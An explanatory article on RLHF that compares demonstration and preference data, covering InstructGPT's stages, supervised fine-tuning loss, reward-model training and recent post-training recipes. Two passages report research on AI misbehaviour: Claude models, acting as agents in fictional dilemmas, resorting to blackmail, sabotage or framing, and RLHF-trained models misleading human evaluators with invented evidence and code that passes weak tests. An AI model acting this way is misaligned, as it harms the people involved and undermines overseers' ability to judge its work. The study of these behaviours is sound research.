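# Demonstration and preference data in RLHF: why both are collected and what they cost

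## The stages of RLHF and the data each one uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful advice or summarising an article well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. For language models, RLHF runs in stages. One stage uses example answers written by people, another uses people's judgements of answers a model has written, and a third uses only prompts, the requests a user might type.

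A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after further training, named Bush, gave the dates of the presidency and stopped. Developers call this further training *post-training*, and RLHF is part of it.

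The *policy* is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A *demonstration* is a prompt with a complete answer, written as an example to imitate. A *comparison* is a prompt with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better. *Preference data* is a set of comparisons. A *reward model* is a second model, trained on comparisons to give any answer a single score.

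### One prompt through the stages

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built in 2022 from its base model GPT-3. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but most later accounts of RLHF still start from the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). One of the paper's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", has no single right answer and could appear in any of the three datasets.

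**Supervised fine-tuning** uses demonstrations. A labeller (OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the work) reads a prompt and writes the answer that a good assistant should give. The record contains only the prompt and that answer. Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The result is the *SFT model*, which treats a request as something to answer.

**Comparison collection.** The SFT model now answers the same prompt several times. It picks among probable tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. Suppose there are four:

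- A gives five workable ideas.
- B gives five that largely repeat each other.
- C stops after three.
- D offers a short sermon on gratitude and no list.

A labeller reads four answers to the same prompt and ranks them from best to worst. The record contains the prompt, the answers and the ranking. The labeller doesn't write any of the answers, and a careful person might have improved even the top-ranked one. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

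**Reward model training.** This stage uses the rankings already collected and requires no new human data. Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score. Training pushes the score of the better answer in each pair above that of the worse one. The resulting model can score answers no labeller has seen, which the last stage depends on. Ouyang and colleagues treat comparison collection and reward model training as a single step, which is why most accounts describe three stages.

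**Reinforcement learning.** The record for this stage contains only the career prompt. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A deduction from the score, called the KL penalty, grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model. No person reads these answers during training. The resulting model can be the finished product or the starting point for another round, in which it answers new prompts and labellers compare the answers. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons used answers from SFT models.

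The models named InstructGPT also used a fourth kind of data, ordinary pretraining text. Reinforcement learning included some updates on this text because without them the policy's scores fell on several academic language tests.

### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

The sizes of the three training sets look simple until one asks who wrote the prompts.

| Dataset | One record | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers |
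|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Prompt and a written answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Comparisons | Prompt and 4–9 ranked model answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompt alone | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Labellers wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts, while customers supplied every prompt for reinforcement learning. OpenAI needed the labellers' prompts to get started. It wanted to train an instruction-following model on the instructions real users give, but people who used GPT-3 rarely sent it any, since a base model did little with them. Instead, they typed the opening of a text and let the model continue it.

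The labellers wrote the first prompts, which were of three kinds. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the labellers were asked to keep varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their labels. The rest were based on the uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's service. To protect the applicants, a separate labeller first rewrote those descriptions as vague, general tasks.

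OpenAI used demonstrations on these prompts to train a first InstructGPT model by supervised learning alone, and put it on its platform in early 2021. Customers then began sending it instructions. Ouyang and colleagues collected these customer prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where users saw a notice that their prompts could become training data. They left out customers' production traffic. They removed near-duplicates that shared a long opening, took at most 200 prompts per user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. Training and test prompts came from different users, so the final evaluation covered customers whose prompts were not used in training.

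The demonstrations therefore started the training and also produced the model that people sent prompts to. Most of the later data is based on those prompts.

The figures of 13,000 and 33,000 are a poor guide to how much human work went into each set. The first overstates the work on demonstrations, because many records share an instruction. When a labeller supplied K worked examples, the team could build K records, each with one example as the target and the others as context in the prompt. The answers were also often short, with half of the demonstrations on labeller-written prompts running to 18 tokens or fewer. The second figure understates the work on comparisons. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so the 33,207 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and the team trained the reward model on all of them.

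### What the two datasets bought

In the best-known InstructGPT result, labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A little human data more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

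Two features of the evaluation could have inflated these numbers. Labellers who had produced the training data also judged the outputs, so the model might have learnt their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of that data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from people who were already using InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

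Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with worked examples did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning did best. Comparisons therefore added something that these demonstrations had not supplied. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount, because the final models had also had far more human input than the SFT models. It also doesn't show how well comparisons would have worked without demonstrations before them.

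### Comparisons came first

RLHF began with comparisons alone, and researchers added demonstrations later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of this work. Much of the appeal was that the method needed no demonstrations, since it was meant for behaviour that people can recognise but may be unable to perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman body. In 2018, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues started the agents' training with demonstrations of human play. They also added the human play to the preference data,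 on the assumption that it was always better than the agent's.

Research on language models repeated this sequence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 using human comparisons and reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning on examples. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its continuations of a text more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarising took 60,000, and even then the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

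A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added a supervised stage at the start. Their demonstrations were free because Reddit users had already written summaries of their own posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used it to train the summarization model with PPO. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. InstructGPT kept this sequence but widened the task from summaries to any request. No ready-made set of suitable answers existed for that task, so OpenAI had to pay people to write them.

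### What remains of the recipe in 2025 and 2026

The companies with the strongest models publish little about their training, so most of the evidence comes from models with publicly released weights. The training recipes for these models have grown to use more data and more stages. According to the web edition of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, Tülu 3, from late 2024, already used about a million demonstrations and a million comparison pairs.

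Nearly all training pipelines still include supervised fine-tuning, though other models now write most of the example answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA trained on more than seven million such examples. Reinforcement learning also remains in use, and much of it now uses verifiable rewards, which are scores from automatic checks, such as whether a final answer is correct or software passes a test.

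The middle part of the process, collecting human comparisons and training a reward model on them, varies most. Mellum 2's developers left it out because a program could check the answer to every one of their training prompts (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Arcee used a reward model only for prompts that had no clear right answer (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with RLHF but uses a public reward model and collects no new human labels. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, which requires only a small set of human annotations. Other developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) counts DPO among the three main techniques of current post-training.

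NVIDIA, however, still ended the training of Nemotron 3 Super with a separate RLHF stage, using a judge model trained partly on newly collected human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for the successor model, the company put a specialist chat model through several rounds of RLHF and then used it as one of the final model's teachers. Human comparisons seem to remain in use longest for open-ended conversation, where a program can't check the answer to a request like the one about a flagging career.

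Anyone planning such a pipeline therefore needs to know whether demonstrations and comparisons have to be collected separately or one dataset could serve both purposes, and how many people and how much time and money each requires.

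## What supervised fine-tuning learns from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning continues the base model's next-token training, this time on demonstrations. Call the prompt x and the tokens of the written answer y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the model to lower one number, the loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gives to the writer's next token, given the prompt and the writer's earlier tokens. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the loss is minus the log probability of the whole answer. If the model gave each of the writer's tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

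Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and a labeller wrote "That is Canberra". Treat each word as one token, use natural logarithms and make up the probabilities:

| Token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
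| Whole answer | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Over three quarters of the initial loss comes from "That", even though the choice of this word hardly matters, since "The capital is Canberra" would have been just as good. Most of the improvement comes from the same word. If the first and last probabilities were exchanged, so that the model gave "That" 0.50 and "Canberra" 0.05, the loss would still be 3.91, but the model would rarely name the right city.

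The training loss usually excludes the prompt's tokens. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on one of the first openly released chat models, describes setting the loss on these tokens to zero, so that only the loss on answer tokens updates the model. The model therefore learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and another marker ends each answer. The model learns to stop by learning to predict this end marker.

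### What the later stages get from it

A base model may respond to a question with more questions, as Goldberg notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Ranking such outputs would teach a reward model little about what makes a good answer. Suppose a base model gives an acceptable answer one time in a hundred. Four samples will then include at least one acceptable answer about 4% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the rate to one in two, they will include one about 94% of the time, and labellers will spend their time on real attempts at the task.

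Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces. Goldberg gives the example of a model that never says "I don't know", which no reward can encourage it to say. One remedy is to demonstrate the phrase first, then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say it.

Getting a model to this point can take very little data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations and no comparisons. Of 50 answers they checked by hand, 44 did what the prompt required, and they rated 25 as excellent. The training set contained no conversations, and in six of ten live chats the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. When the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

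While checking the quality of their demonstrations, Meta's developers compared 180 human-written answers with samples from their SFT model and found that the samples were often as good. According to *Llama 2*, this suggested that they could move annotators from writing more answers to comparing them.

### What imitation leaves out

A demonstration shows a good answer and no bad ones. If the demonstrated answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" and so lowers that of "Sydney", because probabilities add up to one. But it also lowers the probability of every other alternative to the writer's choice, including harmless ones such as opening with "The". Goldberg considers this penalty on rewording a weak objection to supervised learning, because the method works well in practice.

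Goldberg puts more weight on the lack of negative feedback. A learner who only sees examples depends on which ones the teacher picks. If every piece of advice in the dataset is a list of five, the data doesn't rule out that advice always comes as a list of five. A learner who can try something else and hear whether it was wrong can overcome a careless or even hostile choice of examples, provided the teacher judges honestly.

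Because the loss weights all tokens equally, it is a poor guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs, or full passes through the demonstrations. The models were overfitting after one epoch, with their loss on held-out demonstrations getting worse, but labellers preferred the answers of models trained for longer. The team therefore chose which version to keep by reward model score, which predicted labellers' preferences better than the loss did. Since the reward model was trained on comparisons, comparison data helped to choose even the SFT model that served as the baseline for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs started from separate models, trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

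Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing. As training went on, their model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, while its own answers got better, so they chose a version by hand, using 50 prompts. A likely explanation is that repeated passes concentrate the model's probability on one way of phrasing an answer. The model then gives a low probability to a held-out answer that says the same thing in other words, even though its own answer may be good.

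A model trained on demonstrations also depends on the skill of the people who write them. *Llama 2* argues that even proficient annotators vary a lot, so the model learns their poor answers along with the good ones and can do no better than the best writers. Judging is easier than writing, so comparisons can reward an answer that no annotator could have written. The evidence that the best writers limit the model is indirect. Meta showed that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive rounds of RLHF, but it reported no experiment comparing better and worse writers. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, once with filters for quality and style and once without. ChatGPT rated the filtered version half a point higher on a six-point scale. Better training answers produce a better model, but the experiment did not test whether the best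 writers set a limit.

### Demonstrating facts the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk (summarised by the news site The Decoder) that even a correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up. He treats the base model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as training in how to use it. If a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "Sci-Fi", the model already has that fact and learns to report it. Another demonstration might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answer *Solo*. If the film was not in the pretraining data, the model learns to give an answer without having the fact. The labeller can't tell the two cases apart, because nobody has a list of which facts the model has stored.

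Goldberg adds that little harm follows if the model only memorises the answer about *Solo*. But developers want it to generalise from demonstrations, and this one teaches it to guess in general. Reinforcement learning instead scores the guesses, most of which are wrong.

A reader commented under Goldberg's post that InstructGPT's results were evidence against Schulman's argument, because its SFT models made up facts less often than both GPT-3 and the models after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the second comparison held only for the largest model. Neither comment is strong evidence for or against Schulman's argument, which concerns facts that the model has to recall, because OpenAI measured how often models made up facts on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts.

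Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested recall directly. They first checked which facts a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could recall. For each factual question, they gave the model ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected its most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of these answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

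The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping early, after five to ten epochs, left most of them unlearned and did almost no damage. After 50 epochs the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share) − 8.3 × (unknown share)

Each share is the fraction of the training set made up of known or unknown facts that the model has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. A model trained to the end on unknown facts alone got only 56% of the easiest test questions right, those the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. Removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the damage. The most useful demonstrations were of facts the model got right only some of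 the time.

These results confirm the harm that Schulman predicted but not the reason for it. A model might answer wrongly because it has learnt to guess, or because new facts have damaged old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations. They reproduced the effect on newer open models, where accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes as names. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if it were learning to guess, both should have done equal harm. With a million invented facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than four. With 10,000 facts, names partly made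 of code caused an intermediate drop. The damage seems to come from interference. The base model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so changing one representation affects similar ones.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the predictions of an earlier version of the model, much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. This reduced the fall from about 15 points to two, and the model still learnt the new facts.

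Interference explains forgotten facts well, but Schulman's worry remains because neither experiment measured whether a model bluffs more on questions it never could answer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers taught models the contents of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, using either ordinary documents or questions with answers from an assistant. Models trained on the documents recalled the material better and invented less. The researchers suspect that the question-and-answer form may teach the model that the assistant tends to fabricate, but they haven't shown that this is the cause. The practical advice, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues, is to put new knowledge in documents and use demonstrations to show how to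 use knowledge the model already has.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In 2023, supervised fine-tuning seemed to need surprisingly few demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts and answers in a consistent style.

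People judged the resulting model's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. Against GPT-4, then the strongest model, the figure was 43%, and people preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. The same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers from an OpenAI model, did worse. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

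The thousand examples contained about as much answer text as InstructGPT's some 14,000 training and validation demonstrations. Their answers averaged almost 700 tokens, or about 685,000 in total, while the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report imply about 620,000 for InstructGPT. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that such examples take a lot of effort to write and that their model was less robust than commercial ones. It responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

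Meta reached a similar view with more data. Its developers saw clear improvement when they replaced millions of examples from outside sources with several thousand careful ones from paid annotators, and they stopped collecting at 27,540. *Llama 2* reports that tens of thousands of examples were enough for a high-quality result, and that data from different annotation vendors produced noticeably different models.

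Fine-tuning sets have since grown much larger. Lambert puts the set for Tülu 3, from late 2024, at about 300 million tokens. About a year later, the set for OLMo 3, another openly documented model, had about 20 billion. That is more than 25,000 times the size of LIMA's training set, and Lambert reports that other projects have used more than ten times as much as that. NVIDIA's seven million examples for Nemotron 3 Super are part of the same trend. Much of the growth comes from longer answers, because a demonstration for a reasoning model includes the working as well as the result. The number of prompts has even fallen a little.

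The source of the data has changed too. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes starting from skills on which the previous recipe lagged, such as those a benchmark might test. For each skill, the developers gathered public datasets, had models generate new examples, and kept the mixture that produced the best score on that skill alone. Then they combined the mixtures, cut down the largest datasets, and removed examples that overlapped with their tests. Strong models can write good answers to most prompts, but Lambert still sees a need for human writers on unfamiliar tasks, such as professional work in healthcare and law.

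Zhou and colleagues may still be right about what they tested, which was how many examples a model needs to become a decent general assistant. Lambert still considers 1,000 to 10,000 good examples enough for some specialised uses. Recent developers also want demonstrations to improve mathematics, coding and long reasoning. They would have little reason to train on 20 billion tokens of demonstrations if demonstrations taught only style.

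### Which demonstrations carry over to new cases

Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so it matters how well a model generalizes from the examples it is given. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting as an autonomous agent, could pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took such actions in 22% of cases.

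Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction to consider ethics and transparency, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant acted equally well in both sets, but it explained its reasons more often in the second. Training on the second set lowered the rate to about 3%.

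This fits the way the loss works, because a model trained by imitation can learn only what is in the text. In many of the original transcripts the assistant just did its task, so few tokens explained why it should not use the blackmail material.

In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a considered reply. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million tokens in which the agent faced the dilemma itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour, which suggests that it had learnt more than how to pass one evaluation.

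Changing the subject was not enough by itself. Claude had drafted the replies and then rewritten them to fit its constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The quality of the reasoning in the answers made most of the difference. Even so, the researchers conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and they prefer to combine them with documents about the constitution and further reinforcement learning. They ran most of these experiments on mid-sized Claude models with Anthropic's own tests, so it's unclear how widely the numbers apply.

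### Using demonstrations again on a new base model

The SFT loss is calculated from a prompt, a written answer and the probabilities that the current model gives to the answer's tokens. It does not depend on where the answer came from, so a developer with a new base model can train it on the same text. A comparison, by contrast, records a judgement about answers that a particular model wrote.

Developers can also reuse demonstrations across models. They usually store a conversation as a plain list of messages, each with the speaker's role, and a short program adds the markers each model needs. Zhou and colleagues could therefore train a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the existing Alpaca set. In 2026 Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from the same set to train Qwen 2.5, a model from a different company, and its answers improved.

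Old demonstrations lose value. Tülu 3 dropped some datasets because newer ones were better. The argument about unknown facts also applies more strongly when demonstrations are reused on a new base model, as Goldberg pointed out when people began training open models on GPT's answers. The new model knows a different set of facts, so it may learn to decline questions it could have answered and to make up answers that the original model knew. A developer who filters out unknown facts has to repeat the check for every new base model, even if the demonstrations haven't changed.

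## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison records only which of the two answers shown was preferred, not how good either one is. The reward model has to learn from many comparisons how to score answers on a general scale, including new ones.

### From two scores to a probability

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength s, and suppose that an answer's chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

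P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An answer three times as strong as its rival then wins three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so write each strength as e to the power r, where r is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give one half.

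The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's verdict:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A reward model learns to predict a labeller's choice on the same principle that supervised fine-tuning uses to train a model to predict a writer's next token. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

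| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that A wins | Loss if the labeller chose A | Loss if the labeller chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the score of the response the labeller chose relative to the score of the other. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B. Labels the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether they are informative or mistaken.

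If many people judged the same pair and 73% chose A, scoring A 1.0 higher than B would give the lowest average loss. The difference in scores thus estimates the log odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other. Most pairs have too few labels to show the odds directly, so the model has to infer them from similar pairs. If training repeats the same few verdicts, the model can instead lower the loss by pushing the scores in those pairs further apart. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model trained for more than one epoch quickly overfitted, although their SFT models had benefited from 16.

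The loss needs no absolute grades, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so labellers don't have to be equally strict. A labeller who would score every answer two points lower than a colleague can still rank the answers in the same order. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on relative judgements and keeps ratings of single answers as supplementary information.

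The formula makes a strong assumption that a single scale can describe people's choices. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula also doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict. If half the labellers always want the shorter answer and half always want the longer one, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, just as it would be if none of them cared about length. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that the reward model has to compress into one number.

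### Learning from a whole ranking

Take the four answers to InstructGPT's career prompt, and suppose a labeller ranked them A, B, C, D while the reward model scored them 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.3. The ranking gives six pairs:

| Pair | Difference in scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |
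| C over D | 1.0 | 0.31 |

The loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs, 0.26. Without averaging, a ranking of nine answers, which gives 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which gives six.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all these pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same answer for eight separate updates, much like training for eight epochs. They instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that the pairs contributed to one update together. The reward model then stopped overfitting and predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also took less computation, because the model had to process each answer only once for all of its pairs. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.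 The team left out pairs that labellers had marked as tied.

A ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits. It yields 36 pairs, and 36 unrelated comparisons could carry 36 bits. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeller misreads the worst of four answers and ranks it first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

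### What demonstrations lack, and what they supply

The loss subtracts the score of a rejected answer from the score of a preferred one, and a demonstration supplies only the preferred answer. Without a rejected answer, training could only raise the score of the written one. The easiest way to do that is to give every answer a high score, which would be useless for choosing between them. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because probabilities, unlike scores, have to add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others.

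A developer could make comparisons from demonstrations by pairing each one with a model's answer and assuming that the person's answer is better, as Ibarz and colleagues did with human play in Atari games. For language models, many of the resulting labels would be wrong. Meta found that its SFT model's samples were often as good as its annotators' answers.

Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the reward model's scores. Adding five to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the loss stays the same. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then meant that an answer scored higher than the demonstrations did on average.

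Training on comparisons doesn't make a reward model's scores comparable across prompts. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss. A poem that scores two is therefore not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores one.

A preferred answer may still be bad, and would then make a poor demonstration. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that it is only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong.

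### Is judging easier than writing?

The case for comparisons depends largely on the claim that people can judge answers they could not write. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data and applies it to AI models as well as people. One of his examples uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Most people could choose a favourite in a few seconds but would need much longer to write a better poem.

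The claim has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. InstructGPT offers some support from models rather than people. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model of six billion parameters to train policies of up to 175 billion, so a useful reward model can be much smaller than the model whose answers it scores.

The best recent evidence about people addresses a related question, whether comparing is easier than grading. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they created by varying the prompt. Practising lawyers then either compared two pieces of work or scored one against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria. The ranking from the comparisons closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The average correlation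 for the rubric scores was 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long.

Single comparisons were far less reliable than the ranking built from many of them. They matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also doesn't show why the lawyers preferred the versions they did. If the better versions were also longer, a preference for length would have produced part of the same order. The result supports comparing over scoring, but it doesn't show how much easier comparing is than writing, because none of the lawyers had to write anything.

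The claim is weakest for long and technical answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) identifies long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics as difficult cases. A judge can easily miss one false statement among many, and someone who can't follow the code may judge it by its style. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared coding answers from the point of view of an imagined user. Several later said they had skimmed the longest answers and relied on rules of thumb. Agreement between people was about 94% on the ordinary prompts and 40% on longer, personalised ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples were small and judging for somebody else is hard in itself.

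Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudge answers when time is short. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. On the passages, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time about answers from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the programs, they were wrong 31% of the time, even though they could run the code.

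The researchers then trained the models with RLHF. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, they imitated the evaluators' habit of writing a few simple tests. The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. Evaluators' error rates rose to between 48% and 59% on the passages and to 46% on the programs. Some answers supported a wrong conclusion with invented or carefully selected evidence, and some faulty programs passed all the evaluators' tests.

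These were small models with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators judged single answers instead of pairs. But a person who can't tell whether an answer is correct will not reliably pick the correct one from two. The time limit also matters a great deal, because the study's correct answers for the passages came from groups of three to five people who had no limit. People could judge this material, but not quickly. The claim that judging is easier than writing holds best when a reader can see the quality of an answer by reading it once, as with the goldfish poems. Reliably judging a program or a long factual report can take as much expertise as writing it, and much of the time that writing it would take.

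### How much one comparison is worth

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired for the evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier summarisation work, the researchers themselves agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so careless contractors alone do not explain the disagreement.

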